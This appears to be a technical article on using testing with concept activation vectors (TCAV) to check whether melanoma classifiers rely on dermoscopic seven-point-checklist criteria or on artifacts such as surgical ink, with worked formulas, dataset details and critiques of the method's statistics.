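# Testing skin lesion classifiers with concept activation vectors and dermoscopic criteria

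## Melanoma classifiers, dermoscopic criteria and the question being tested

Melanoma is a cancer of the melanocytes, the cells that give skin its pigment. Surgery can usually cure a thin melanoma, but a deep one is often fatal, so doctors try to distinguish early melanomas from nevi (ordinary moles), which are harmless growths of the same cells. Researchers have trained neural networks to make this distinction from photographs. *Analysis of skin lesion images with deep learning* (Steppan and Hanke, 2021) cites several studies in which such networks matched or outperformed dermatologists. The networks give a diagnosis without reasons. Testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV) is a way to check whether a trained network's output depends on something a person can name, such as a particular structure inside a mole.

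### What dermoscopy shows

Most moles look like brown patches to the naked eye. Dermatologists examine suspicious ones through a dermatoscope, a hand-held skin microscope with its own light, which shows lines, dots, areas of colour and blood vessels. This technique, called dermoscopy, is painless and leaves the skin intact. The review *Dermoscopy of Melanoma and Non-melanoma Skin Cancers* reports that it significantly improves the diagnosis of pigmented lesions in practice. A dermoscopic criterion is a structure seen through a dermatoscope that helps to decide the diagnosis.

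Experienced dermatologists weigh many such structures at once. Others can use scoring rules, of which the most relevant here is the seven-point checklist that Giuseppe Argenziano and colleagues published in 1998. According to *Seven Point Checklist*, a reference page by De Rosa, Russo, Argenziano and colleagues, the group examined 117 melanomas and 225 atypical nevi (moles irregular enough to worry a doctor) and chose seven criteria that often accompanied melanoma.

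Three of the seven criteria are major. An atypical pigment network is a grid of brown lines that vary in colour, thickness and spacing, whereas a typical network is even. A blue-whitish veil is an irregular, structureless blue area under a whitish haze like ground glass. An atypical vascular pattern consists of blood vessels that appear as dots or irregular lines.

The other four are minor. Irregular streaks are dark lines or finger-like projections spread unevenly around the lesion's edge. Irregular dots and globules are small rounded spots of pigment that vary in size and colour and are scattered asymmetrically. Irregular blotches are uneven dark patches with no structure inside them. Regression structures are white, scar-like areas or fine blue-grey granules, which appear where scar tissue and pigment-filled scavenger cells have replaced part of the lesion.

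The points come from odds ratios. An odds ratio divides the odds of finding a criterion in a melanoma by the odds of finding it in a nevus, so a criterion with a ratio of 1 does not help distinguish the two. Criteria with a ratio above 5 are classed as major and get two points, and the rest are minor and get one. A lesion with a total of 3 or more is suspicious, so one major and one minor criterion are enough, as are three minor ones, but a single major criterion is not.

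For example, De Rosa and colleagues give one lesion a score of 4, with 2 points for an atypical network, 1 for brown-black blotches and 1 for an area of regression. The pathologist confirmed a melanoma 1 mm thick. Another lesion has only regression structures and scores 1, well under the threshold, but it was also a melanoma, at its earliest stage. De Rosa and colleagues advise a biopsy for lesions of that kind whatever the score.

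At a threshold of 3, the checklist had a sensitivity of 95% (the share of melanomas it flagged) and a specificity of 75% (the share of nevi it did not flag). A later revision lowered the threshold to a single criterion, with a reported sensitivity of 85–93% and a specificity of 45–48%. The two sets of figures are not directly comparable. They must come from different lesions or different observers, because lowering the threshold cannot reduce sensitivity on the same readings of the same lesions.

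How strongly each criterion points to cancer also depends on the lesions. *Super-High Magnification Dermoscopy in 190 Clinically Atypical Pigmented Lesions* gives the frequency of all seven criteria in 117 benign and 73 malignant lesions. A blue-whitish veil appeared in 67.1% of the malignant lesions and 15.4% of the benign ones, an odds ratio of about 11. An atypical network appeared in 80.8% of the malignant lesions, but also in 48.7% of the benign ones. Irregular blotches (31.5% against 34.2%) and irregular dots or globules (24.7% against 30.8%) were no more common in malignant lesions than in benign ones. All these lesions already looked atypical, so the benign ones were hard cases, and the contrast would probably be sharper among ordinary moles. But a classifier that ignored irregular dots or globules would have lost little accuracy on lesions like these.

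### Two sets of images with expert labels

A concept test needs images in which an expert has marked each criterion as present or absent. Two public collections supply most of them.

Kawahara and colleagues at Simon Fraser University published Derm7pt in 2019. It holds 1,011 lesion cases, each with a diagnosis and a label for each of the seven checklist criteria. Nearly every case has both an ordinary close-up photograph and a dermoscopic image, which is why the university's *7-point criteria evaluation Database* gives the total as over 2,000 images. Concept tests use the dermoscopic images.

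PH2 is smaller and more uniform. Dermatologists at the Pedro Hispano hospital in Matosinhos, Portugal, took all 200 images with the same equipment at 20-fold magnification. The lesions are 80 common nevi, 80 atypical nevi and 40 melanomas. Each image comes with an outline of the lesion, a diagnosis, and labels for colours, pigment network, dots and globules, streaks, regression areas and blue-whitish veil. PH2 has no labels for vascular structures or blotches, as Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, so it covers only five of the seven criteria.

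Lucieri, Malik and colleagues (2020), in *On Interpretability of Deep Learning based Skin Lesion Classifiers*, used both collections for an early concept test on a skin lesion classifier. From Derm7pt they kept only the 823 images of melanomas and nevi. They dropped the seborrheic keratoses (harmless, wart-like growths) because there were only 45. The table gives the paper's counts and the diagnosis that each form of a criterion suggests.

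| Criterion | Form | Checklist points | Points towards | Derm7pt images (of 823) | PH2 images (of 200) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pigment network | Atypical | 2 | Melanoma, though many atypical nevi have it | 216 | 116 |
| Pigment network | Typical | 0 | Nevus | 335 | 84 |
| Blue-whitish veil | Present | 2 | Melanoma | 182 | 36 |
| Vascular pattern | Atypical | 2 | Melanoma | Not counted | No label |
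| Streaks | Irregular | 1 | Melanoma | 237 | 30, regular and irregular together |
| Streaks | Regular | 0 | Benign lesion | 96 | See above |
| Dots and globules | Irregular | 1 | Melanoma | 390 | 59 |
| Dots and globules | Regular | 0 | Nevus | 300 | 54 |
| Blotches | Irregular | 1 | Melanoma | Not counted | No label |
| Regression structures | Present | 1 | Melanoma | 233 | 25 |

The two rows marked "not counted" are criteria that Lucieri and colleagues left out of their analysis, although Derm7pt has labels for them. The PH2 column also shows that a criterion can be only loosely linked to diagnosis. PH2 contains 116 lesions with an atypical network but only 40 melanomas, so at least 76 of its 160 nevi have one too. The labels are a matter of judgement, since dermatologists often disagree about whether a criterion is present.

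### From an image to a melanoma score

A melanoma classifier takes an image as input and outputs a few numbers. The image is a grid of pixels, each with a red, green and blue value. Each layer of the network combines the numbers from the previous layer, using weights learned in training, to produce a new list of numbers. The list that a layer produces for an image is the image's activation at that layer. Early layers tend to respond to edges and textures, and later ones to larger patterns.

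The last layer produces one number for each diagnosis, the logit. A final step, the softmax function, turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

where $z_k$ is the logit for diagnosis $k$ and the sum runs over all the diagnoses. The network that Lucieri and colleagues examined has three outputs: nevus, melanoma and seborrheic keratosis. Suppose its logits for some image are 2 for melanoma, 1 for nevus and 0 for keratosis. The melanoma probability is then about 0.67. If the nevus logit falls to 0 and nothing else changes, the melanoma probability climbs to about 0.79 even though the melanoma logit has stayed where it was. This is one reason why concept tests usually work with the logit, which isolates the evidence for a single diagnosis.

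Steppan and Hanke describe how most classifiers of this kind are built. Developers take a network already trained to classify ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories, replace its final layers with new ones for skin diagnoses, and continue training on lesion images. Each training step adjusts the weights to reduce $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the network assigns to the correct diagnosis $y$. This penalty grows as that probability shrinks.

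This procedure labels each image only with the correct diagnosis, not with features such as veils or irregular streaks. The network may learn to respond to those features because they help to predict melanoma, but it may respond just as readily to anything else in the picture that does.

### Why accuracy leaves the question open

Ink, for example, can be associated with melanoma in a training set because surgeons often draw on the skin around lesions they intend to remove, and they remove the lesions that worry them. Suppose that ink appears in 30% of the melanoma images and 5% of the nevus images (invented but plausible figures). The odds ratio is then about 8, which would make ink a major criterion if it were scored the way the seven-point checklist scores dermoscopic features.

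Testing the network on new images from the same clinics would not expose the problem. Those images contain ink in the same proportions, so a network that uses ink scores higher than one that ignores it. Developers usually report the AUC, the probability that the network ranks a randomly chosen melanoma above a randomly chosen nevus. Using ink to rank the images raises the AUC, just as using a blue-white veil does.

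Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, measured how markings in gentian violet, a common surgical ink, affected a commercial network approved as a medical device in Europe. They used three sets of images with 130 pigmented lesions in each. With the markings in view, the network's specificity fell from 84.1% to 45.8%, as quoted by Rahman and colleagues. At those rates, the network would wrongly flag about 16 of every 100 harmless nevi without ink and about 54 with it. Healio's *Avoid skin markings in dermoscopic images for analysis training* (2019) reports the researchers' explanation that the markings raised the melanoma probability of nevi, which led to the false positives.

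The study establishes that ink changed the network's output, but not how the network came to respond to ink. The most likely explanation is that suspicious lesions are habitually marked. Rahman and colleagues cite a study of seven visual artifacts (features of the image that are not part of the lesion's pathology, such as ink, rulers, hair or dark corners), which concluded that current methods for correcting bias from such artifacts do not eliminate it from skin lesion models.

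A melanoma classifier with a high AUC may raise its melanoma logit in response to the dermoscopic criteria, as a dermatologist would want, in response to artifacts, or both. For example, it might rely on pigment patterns in most images and on ink in the minority that have any. DeGrave and colleagues found a similar mixture when they audited five dermatology classifiers with the help of dermatologists and computer-generated variants of images. The classifiers used pigmentation patterns within the lesion, as doctors do, but also the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the photograph. Evidence that a classifier responds to an atypical pigment network therefore does not show that it ignores rulers, so researchers have to test each concept separately.

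Researchers can, in principle, test whether ink affects a classifier's score by drawing on the skin next to a mole and photographing it again, but they cannot add a blue-whitish veil to a patient's mole in the same way. Heat maps, which colour the pixels that most affected a prediction, are also of limited use for testing the veil's effect. Lucieri and colleagues point out that dermoscopic criteria overlap and spread across the whole lesion, so a bright spot on the map could represent the veil, the network of lines beneath it, or both.

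TCAV uses example images with and without a named concept, such as an atypical pigment network or a ruler, to find the direction in a layer's activations that points towards the images with the concept. For each image in a set of melanomas, it then computes whether a small step in that direction would raise the melanoma logit. The TCAV score is the share of images for which it would.

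## Computing a concept vector and its TCAV score

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced TCAV as a way to test a trained network without retraining it. The user needs the network's weights, a concept set, a negative set and some target images, here melanomas. The concept does not have to be one of the network's outputs, so a classifier trained only on diagnoses can still be tested for blue-whitish veil.

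### The concept activation vector

The user first picks a layer $l$. Let $f_l(x)$ be the activation of image $x$ at that layer, a list of $m$ numbers, and let $h_{l,k}$ be the rest of the network, which maps that activation to the logit for diagnosis $k$. The user then runs the concept set and the negative set through the network up to layer $l$ and saves the activations.

In a convolutional network, the activation is a grid. In ResNet-50, a common choice for skin lesions, the last block turns a 224 × 224-pixel image into a grid of 7 × 7 positions with 2,048 numbers at each. Kim and colleagues flatten the grid into one list, which here has 100,352 entries. Rahman and colleagues average over the positions instead, which leaves 2,048 entries.

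Next comes a linear classifier that separates the two sets of activations. It computes $v \cdot a + b$ for an activation $a$ and predicts "concept" when the result is positive. Logistic regression, one way to fit it, finds the weights $v$ and the offset $b$ that minimise

$$\sum_i \log\left(1 + e^{-t_i (v \cdot a_i + b)}\right) + \lambda \lVert v \rVert^2$$

where $t_i$ is $+1$ for a concept image and $-1$ for a negative one. Each term is close to zero when the image lies well on its own side of the boundary, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty on large weights.

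The boundary is the flat surface where $v \cdot a + b = 0$. The vector $v$ stands at right angles to it and points to the concept side. Divided by its own length, it is the concept activation vector:

$$v_C^l = \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

In a layer with only two numbers, a classifier with weights $(4, -3)$ has length 5, so its CAV is $(0.8, -0.6)$.

With 100,352 numbers per image and perhaps 200 images, a linear classifier can almost always separate the training images perfectly, whatever their labels. Accuracy therefore has to be measured on images the classifier has not seen, and Rahman and colleagues hold out a quarter of the images for this. *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this accuracy, which shows whether the layer encodes the concept, from the later steps, which show whether the melanoma logit depends on it. A network can easily encode the veil, for example,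 without using it to compute that logit.

Kim and colleagues also suggest checking what a CAV has captured by sorting new images by how closely their activations align with it. When they sorted pictures of stripes using a CAV built from photographs of chief executives, the top three were pinstripes, probably because of the executives' suits. A CAV for veil could likewise pick up other features that the veil images share.

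### Concept sensitivity and the score

Concept sensitivity is the rate at which the logit changes as the activation moves along the CAV:

$$S_{C,k,l}(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{h_{l,k}(f_l(x) + \epsilon v_C^l) - h_{l,k}(f_l(x))}{\epsilon} = \nabla h_{l,k}(f_l(x)) \cdot v_C^l$$

The gradient $\nabla h_{l,k}$ lists how fast the logit rises with each number in the activation. One backward pass through the network gives it, and a dot product with the CAV completes the calculation. The TCAV score is the share of target images $X_k$ with a positive sensitivity:

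$$\mathrm{TCAV}_{C,k,l} = \frac{N_{+}}{|X_k|}$$

where $N_{+}$ is the number of target images whose sensitivity is above zero and $|X_k|$ is the number of all target images.

Take the two-number layer again, and suppose that the melanoma logit is the product $a_1 a_2$. The gradient is then $(a_2, a_1)$, and the CAV $(0.8, -0.6)$ gives a sensitivity of $0.8a_2 - 0.6a_1$. Five melanomas might come out like this:

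| Activation $(a_1, a_2)$ | Gradient $(a_2, a_1)$ | Sensitivity | Positive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 0.2 | Yes |
| (2, 1) | (1, 2) | −0.4 | No |
| (1, 2) | (2, 1) | 1.0 | Yes |
| (3, 1) | (1, 3) | −1.0 | No |
| (1, 3) | (3, 1) | 1.8 | Yes |

Three of the five directional derivatives are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.6. This does not mean that the concept supplies 60% of the logit or that 60% of the melanomas show it. The calculation includes every target image, whether or not the lesion has a veil. Each derivative measures the effect of a small step in the activations, which may not match any change a real lesion could undergo.

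Kim and colleagues use all images labelled with the diagnosis as targets. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021), which examines how an attacker could manipulate such scores, uses the images that the network assigns to the class. For a melanoma classifier, the second choice leaves out the melanomas that the network missed, which may be of most interest.

The same formulas can be used to compare two concepts. If the negative set contains typical pigment networks and the concept set contains atypical ones, the CAV points from typical to atypical. Kim and colleagues call this a relative CAV and recommend it for related concepts, whose separate CAVs often point in similar directions.

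### Testing the score against random CAVs

Any two piles of images produce a CAV, including two random piles, and that CAV produces a score. Kim and colleagues therefore train the CAV many times, typically 500, each time against a new random negative set. They then apply a two-sided t-test to the $n$ scores, with mean $\bar{T}$ and standard deviation $s$:

$$t = \frac{\bar{T} - 0.5}{s / \sqrt{n}}$$

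If the test rejects a mean TCAV score of 0.5, the concept counts as related to the class. A score well below 0.5 can also pass the test, in which case the concept tends to lower the class logit.

The other common design estimates the chance level instead of assuming 0.5. A random CAV, trained with random images in place of the concept set, goes through the same steps, and the test compares its scores with the concept's. Rahman and colleagues ran each concept 20 times, with 20 random runs for comparison, and used Welch's t-test, which allows the two groups to have different variances:

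$$t = \frac{\bar{T}_C - \bar{T}_R}{\sqrt{s_C^2/n_C + s_R^2/n_R}}$$

Here $C$ marks the concept runs and $R$ the random ones. Comparing the two matters when the scores of random CAVs do not average 0.5, which can happen if every run reuses some of the same images. A concept with an average score of 0.72 is well above 0.5 but only slightly above random CAVs that average 0.70.

If none of the seven checklist criteria mattered and their tests were independent, there would be about a 30% chance that at least one would pass at the 0.05 level. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.007 for seven. Kim and colleagues divided by two. Rahman and colleagues used the less strict Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no larger than $0.05 \times \text{rank}/m$. The concept with that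 p-value passes, as do all those ranked before it. With p-values of 0.001, 0.010, 0.020, 0.040, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, one concept passes under Bonferroni and three pass under Benjamini-Hochberg.

Kim and colleagues report that the t-test removed a spurious result in which a "dotted" concept scored high for zebras at one layer. Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, got much worse results. They tested texture concepts on great white sharks and colour concepts on aprons, pairs they chose because a link seemed unlikely, and found the concept significant at every layer they tried. The network may in fact use texture to recognise sharks, but a test that never comes out negative gives little evidence that a concept matters.

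Part of the trouble is that many repeats make small differences significant. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.25, 500 runs give a standard error of about 0.011, and a mean of 0.53 is significant at the 0.01 level. Pfau and colleagues also found that the scores of random vectors do not follow a normal distribution and that the t-test underestimates their spread. They replaced it with a permutation test, which shuffles the labels of the concept images, retrains the CAV, and repeats this 500 times. The p-value is the share of shuffled CAVs whose score lies at least as far from 0.5 as the real one. Combined with a different sensitivity measure, this test reduced false positives to 5% for aprons and 13% for sharks, and to zero after correction for multiple tests. With the ordinary TCAV sensitivity, it still flagged 60% of the shark results before correction.

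### Choosing the layer

Each layer has its own CAV and its own score, so the user has to choose one layer or report several. Kim and colleagues found that linear classifiers could detect simple concepts such as colours at every layer of a photograph classifier, but detected objects and people more accurately in later layers. Late layers therefore seem better suited to a concept as complicated as an atypical vascular pattern, but in the networks most often used for skin lesions, the formula causes a problem at the last layers.

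Suppose that only average pooling and a linear head follow the chosen layer. Write $a_{cij}$ for the activation in channel $c$ at position $(i,j)$ of an $H \times W$ grid. Pooling averages each channel over the grid, and the head multiplies each average by a weight $w_c$ and adds an offset $b$:

$$h(a) = \sum_c w_c \left( \frac{1}{HW} \sum_{i,j} a_{cij} \right) + b$$

The derivative with respect to any single activation is

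$$\frac{\partial h}{\partial a_{cij}} = \frac{w_c}{HW}$$

No activation appears on the right-hand side, so the gradient is the same for every image. The sensitivity, which is the dot product of that gradient and the CAV, is therefore also one fixed number:

$$S = \frac{1}{HW} \sum_c w_c \sum_{i,j} v_{cij}$$

When the directional derivative is the same for every image, the TCAV score is 1 if the derivative is positive and 0 otherwise. The score is then saturated, and replacing the melanoma images with unrelated photographs would not change it.

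Suppose the pooled layer has two channels and the head weights are $(2, -1)$. A CAV at an angle $\theta$ to the first axis is $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$, which gives a sensitivity of $2\cos\theta - \sin\theta$. At 60 degrees the sensitivity is 0.13 and the TCAV score is 1. At 66 degrees the sensitivity is −0.10 and the score is 0. The score changes at 63.4 degrees, where the CAV is perpendicular to the head weights. A slightly different sample of negative images could easily turn a CAV by six degrees.

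Rahman and colleagues got a TCAV score of exactly 0 or 1 in every run of their own code on the last layers of ResNet-50 and EfficientNet-B0. With Captum, a widely used interpretability library, 95.8% of the scores were exactly 0 or 1.

When each CAV scores either 0 or 1, averaging over repeats can be misleading. If 16 of 20 CAVs land on the positive side of the boundary and 4 on the negative side, the mean score is 0.8, and a t-test against 0.5 gives a p-value of about 0.004. The 0.8 measures how consistently the CAVs fell on one side. It does not mean that a step towards the concept raises the melanoma logit in 80% of melanomas, because each CAV gives the same answer for all of them. The permutation test cannot detect any effect, because every shuffled CAV also scores 0 or 1, just as far from 0.5 as the real one, so the p-value is always 1.

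Scores also saturate gradually. Pfau and colleagues observed that they move steadily away from 0.5 as the layer approaches the output, and attribute this to the rest of the network becoming closer to linear. Kim and colleagues had interpreted a stronger signal near the output as a more direct influence on the prediction. That may explain part of the increase, but a concept that scores 0.7 in a middle layer and 0.95 in a late one has not necessarily become more important.

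In *E-TCAV*, Aslam, Chattha and colleagues (2026) draw a different conclusion from the same proof. They use the constant gradient to save computation. At the penultimate layer, just before the linear head, a single dot product between the head weights and the CAV replaces a forward and a backward pass for every target image. They argue that if the layers just before the penultimate one give the same scores, the user can skip them and use the penultimate layer's score for the whole final block.

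To test this, they defined the agreement between two layers as one minus the average absolute difference between their TCAV scores, so an agreement of 0.75 means that the scores differ by 0.25 on average. Of their five datasets, one was dermoscopic: ISIC 2019, a large public collection on which they trained networks to separate melanoma from seven other diagnoses. They took eight concepts from Derm7pt, with 70 images each: regular and irregular forms of the pigment network, streaks, dots and globules, and pigmentation. They computed the CAVs either with a linear support vector machine (SVM), which places the boundary as far as possible from the nearest images of both sets, or as the difference between the two sets' mean activations. The table gives the agreement with the pooled layer on the dermoscopic images.

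| Layer tested, counting back from pooling | ResNet-50, means | ResNet-50, SVM | Inception-v3, means | Inception-v3, SVM | DenseNet-121, means | DenseNet-121, SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.000 | 0.762 | 1.000 | 0.708 | 0.896 | 0.870 |
| Second | 0.998 | 0.735 | 0.976 | 0.689 | 0.548 | 0.831 |
| Third | 0.989 | 0.756 | 0.963 | 0.764 | 0.793 | 0.818 |
| Fourth | 0.903 | 0.678 | 0.954 | 0.789 | 0.888 | 0.846 |
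| Fifth | 0.885 | 0.708 | 0.720 | 0.749 | 0.947 | 0.848 |

The two perfect values in the first row follow from the structure of ResNet-50 and Inception-v3, so they are not evidence about melanoma. In these networks, only pooling separates that layer from the penultimate one. A difference of means taken before pooling and then averaged over the grid equals the difference taken after pooling, so the same images must give the same score. The values further down are real findings. With mean-difference CAVs, the results in ResNet-50 and Inception-v3 stay nearly the same over several layers, although agreement in Inception-v3 drops to 0.72 at the fifth. With SVM vectors, which are closer to the original method, agreement in these two networks is only 0.68 to 0.79. In DenseNet-121, agreement with mean-difference CAVs is erratic, falling to 0.55 at the second layer and recovering to 0.95 at the fifth.

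The dermoscopic results support the shortcut for two of the three networks and one of the two kinds of CAV. They don't show whether the shared conclusion is right, because nobody knows which criteria these networks used. Aslam and colleagues found that the shortcut reduced running time by 12% to 32% on a dataset of faces, which hardly matters for a test on a few hundred melanomas. The shortcut makes more sense for their other purpose, computing scores repeatedly during training.

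For a melanoma classifier, a sensible choice is a layer followed by several non-linear steps, such as the output of ResNet-50's third block, with the CAV's held-out accuracy reported next to the score. Computing the score at a second layer helps show whether the result depends on this choice. Pfau and colleagues recommend testing several layers and checking at least that the direction of the effect is the same. A score from the last block can also be reported if it is labelled as a yes-or-no result.

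### Other ways to compute the vector

A linear classifier finds the direction that best separates the two sets, which is not always the direction in which the concept moves the activation. In *Navigating Neural Space* (2022), Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues attribute the difference to "distractors", signals unrelated to the concept that the classifier's weights have to cancel out.

Suppose that adding a veil moves an activation by $(1, 0)$, that brighter surrounding skin moves it by $(1, 1)$, and that brightness varies widely in both sets. A linear classifier with weights $(1, -1)$ separates the sets perfectly because brightness cancels out. Normalizing these weights gives the CAV $(0.71, -0.71)$, which is 45 degrees away from the veil's true direction. If the gradient of the melanoma logit is $(1, 2)$, the true sensitivity to veil is $+1$, but the CAV gives $-0.71$, which has the wrong sign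 despite the perfect separation.

The pattern-based CAV that Pahde and colleagues propose measures how each activation varies with the concept label $t$:

$$v_{\text{pat}} = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \bar{a})(t_i - \bar{t})}{\sum_i (t_i - \bar{t})^2}$$

With a yes-or-no label, this equals the mean activation of the concept set minus that of the negative set. Pattern-based CAV, SignalCAV (the name Aslam and colleagues use) and difference of means therefore give the same vector in the tests discussed here. In the veil example, they give the correct vector, $(1, 0)$, because brightness averages out.

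Brightness averages out only if the two sets are equally bright. If the veil images are brighter by one unit on average, the difference of means becomes $(2, 1)$, which is partly a brightness vector, while the classifier still gives $(1, -1)$. This weakness matters in practice because images with a veil differ from images without one in many ways, most obviously in how often the lesion is a melanoma. Pahde and colleagues report better alignment with the true concept direction for pattern-based CAVs on ISIC 2019, X-ray images and artificial birds. Aslam and colleagues found that the SVM gave higher agreement between layers on ImageNet and recommend it there. Neither vector is reliable in general, but both are quick to compute. If they give different signs for a criterion, the score can't yet be interpreted.

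Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues propose a faster estimator in *FastCAV* (2025). They subtract the mean of all the images, concept and negative together, from the mean of the concept images. Writing $\mu_C$ and $\mu_N$ for the two sets' means and $n_C$ and $n_N$ for their sizes,

$$v_{\text{fast}} = \mu_C - \frac{n_C\,\mu_C + n_N\,\mu_N}{n_C + n_N} = \frac{n_N}{n_C + n_N}\,(\mu_C - \mu_N)$$

The FastCAV vector is the difference of means multiplied by a positive number. Once scaled to unit length, it is the same CAV and gives the same score, so it has the same strength and weakness as the difference of means. FastCAV is faster to compute than an SVM, and Schmalwasser and colleagues report that TCAV leads to similar insights with either.

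### What the sign count discards

The TCAV score keeps only the sign of each sensitivity. Four melanomas with a sensitivity of $+0.01$ and one with $-5$ give a score of 0.8, although the average sensitivity is about $-1$. A sensitivity of exactly zero counts the same as a negative one. Kim and colleagues noted that a measure based on size was possible, and *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* uses the mean sensitivity. Captum's *TCAV Image* tutorial offers aggregation by sign or by magnitude. Magnitudes depend on the scale of the logits and activations, so they are hard to compare between layers or networks. The sign count avoids this problem and is easier to explain to a clinician.

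The gradient also describes only an infinitely small step. Pfau and colleagues instead move the activation a fixed distance $\alpha$ along the CAV and record how much the output changes:

$$s(x) = h(f_l(x) + \alpha v_C^l) - h(f_l(x))$$

The robust concept activation vectors (RCAV) method defines $h$ as the probability of the class after the softmax. Kim and colleagues used the logit instead. With the probability, changes in the other diagnoses' logits also affect $h$. The dataset score is the share of images whose change in $h$ is zero or more, minus 0.5.

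Pfau and colleagues' main evidence for RCAV comes from slides of lymph node tissue. They raised the contrast of the cancerous images in the training set, then changed the contrast of test images by 3% and recorded the effect on the network's output. At an early layer, RCAV ranked pairs of images correctly by sensitivity 92% of the time, against 45% for TCAV, which did especially badly there. At three later layers, TCAV reached 68% to 70% and RCAV 83% to 91%. RCAV did better at every layer, though TCAV was designed to describe whole classes, not to rank single images. The results varied little with step sizes from 0.1 to 100. RCAV scores can also saturate, and Pfau and colleagues note that a linear classifier always gives a score of $+0.5$ or $-0.5$.

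Schnoor and colleagues object to the jump at zero. When a concept hardly affects the logit, the sensitivities lie close to zero, and small errors in the CAV flip them between counting fully and not counting at all. More example images make the CAV more precise but do not settle the score of a truly neutral concept. Their method, α-TCAV, replaces the count by a smooth curve:

$$\mathrm{TCAV}_\alpha = \frac{1}{|X_k|} \sum_{x \in X_k} \Phi(\alpha\, S_{C,k,l}(x))$$

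$\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at zero. As $\alpha$ becomes very large, the smooth score approaches the sign count. This $\alpha$ is unrelated to the step length in RCAV. The next table shows the results of the methods for the same five melanomas, with a step of 1 on the logit for the finite-step column and $\alpha = 1$ for the smooth one.

| Activation | Sensitivity | Change after a step of 1 | $\Phi(S)$ |
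|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.2 | −0.28 | 0.58 |
| (2, 1) | −0.4 | −0.88 | 0.34 |
| (1, 2) | 1.0 | 0.52 | 0.84 |
| (3, 1) | −1.0 | −1.48 | 0.16 |
| (1, 3) | 1.8 | 1.32 | 0.96 |
| Result | 0.6 positive | 0.4 positive | Mean 0.58 |

The first melanoma accounts for the difference between 0.6 and 0.4. Its logit initially rises as the activation moves along the CAV but falls below its starting value by the end of the step.

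For practical use, Schnoor and colleagues divide each sensitivity by $\tau(x)$, its standard deviation across CAVs trained on different samples of images, and average $\Phi(S/\tau)$. Under their assumptions (normally distributed errors and no prior opinion about the concept), each term is the probability that the true sensitivity is positive. They advise training one CAV on all the available images, instead of training many and averaging the scores as Kim and colleagues do. At a layer with a constant gradient, averaging $\Phi(S/\tau)$ would replace the score of 0 or 1 with a probability, which is an improvement, but that probability would still be the same for every melanoma. The α-TCAV experiments used photographs of birds, and the method's performance on skin lesions is unknown.

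### A fault in Captum's accuracy figure

Many users rely on Captum instead of writing this code. Rahman and colleagues found that version 0.9.0 misreports CAV accuracy. Across 2,080 CAVs, the reported accuracy averaged 0.500, ranged from 0.35 to 0.67, and was no higher for concept CAVs than for random ones. It was also 0.5 for a toy example in which the two sets were perfectly separable.

Captum 0.9.0 miscalculates the accuracy of a two-class linear classifier. The classifier outputs a single column of numbers, positive for one class and negative for the other. Captum picks the class by finding the largest entry in each row, and with one column that is always the first. Every image therefore gets the same predicted class, and the reported accuracy is just the share of held-out images that belong to it. Captum's current source code fixes this by adding a second column with the opposite sign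 before picking the larger entry.

The fault affects only the prediction step, which runs after the CAVs have been trained. The CAVs are the classifier's trained weights, as Captum's *Concept-based Interpretability* page explains, so they are sound, and TCAV scores from version 0.9.0 do not need to be recomputed because of this fault. But anyone who used that version's accuracy figures to decide which criteria the network encodes would have discarded good CAVs along with bad ones. They can get a usable figure by projecting the held-out activations onto the saved CAV, pairing each concept image with each negative image, and finding the fraction of pairs in which the concept image lies further along the CAV. A value near 1 means that the CAV separates the two sets, and 0.5 means that it does no better than chance.

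## Choosing example images for the dermoscopic criteria

A CAV for irregular streaks points towards whatever distinguishes the concept images from the negative images. If the labels are right, this includes irregular streaks, but it may also include darker pigment, larger lesions or a diagnosis of melanoma. The fitting procedure does not favour the difference the user had in mind, so the meaning of a TCAV score depends on how the user chose the images.

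### Whole images, masks or patches

Kim and colleagues let the user define a concept with any images that show it, whether or not they come from the network's training data. Some of their sets had only 30 pictures, taken from a search engine. This works for stripes because a picture of striped cloth shows little else.

Lucieri and colleagues could not isolate each dermoscopic criterion by cropping because the criteria overlap within a lesion. A crop around the streaks, for example, also includes the pigment network beside them. The researchers therefore used complete dermoscopic images, which resemble their classifier's training images.

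Cropping would also remove information that some criteria depend on. Under the definitions Lucieri and colleagues follow, dots are regular if they cluster in the centre of the lesion or on the lines of the pigment network, and irregular anywhere else. The regularity of streaks likewise depends on their spread along the edge of the lesion. A close crop shows neither the centre nor the edge. Neural networks also take images of a fixed size, so the crop has to be enlarged, which may make a dot as large as a globule.

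Whole images include everything else in the picture along with the criterion being tested. In *Coherent Concept-based Explanations in Medical Image*, Patrício, Neves and Teixeira (2023) trained a second network to outline lesions, using outlines from HAM10000, a public collection of 10,015 dermoscopic images, and then blacked out every pixel outside the lesion. They did this to train a classifier with built-in concepts, not to run TCAV. For a concept test, masking would remove the surrounding skin and most rulers but leave the other criteria inside the lesion. A classifier trained on unmasked photographs may also respond oddly to a lesion on a black background. Whole images are the safer default, and a second run with masked images would show whether the score changes.

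### The form of the criterion and the negative set

Derm7pt records whether pigment network, streaks, dots and globules, and blotches (which it calls "pigmentation") are absent, present in a benign form or present in a suspicious form. A concept set labelled "present" combines the benign and suspicious forms, which usually point to opposite diagnoses.

A CAV trained on images with any pigment network can be misleading. Nápoles, Grau and Salgueiro (2026), in *Concept Inconsistency in Dermoscopic Concept Bottleneck Models*, counted 381 Derm7pt images with a typical network and 230 with an atypical one. Since 62% of these images show the typical form, the CAV would mostly represent the even grid of an ordinary mole. A low melanoma score for that CAV would not show whether the classifier uses the atypical form, which is the checklist criterion.

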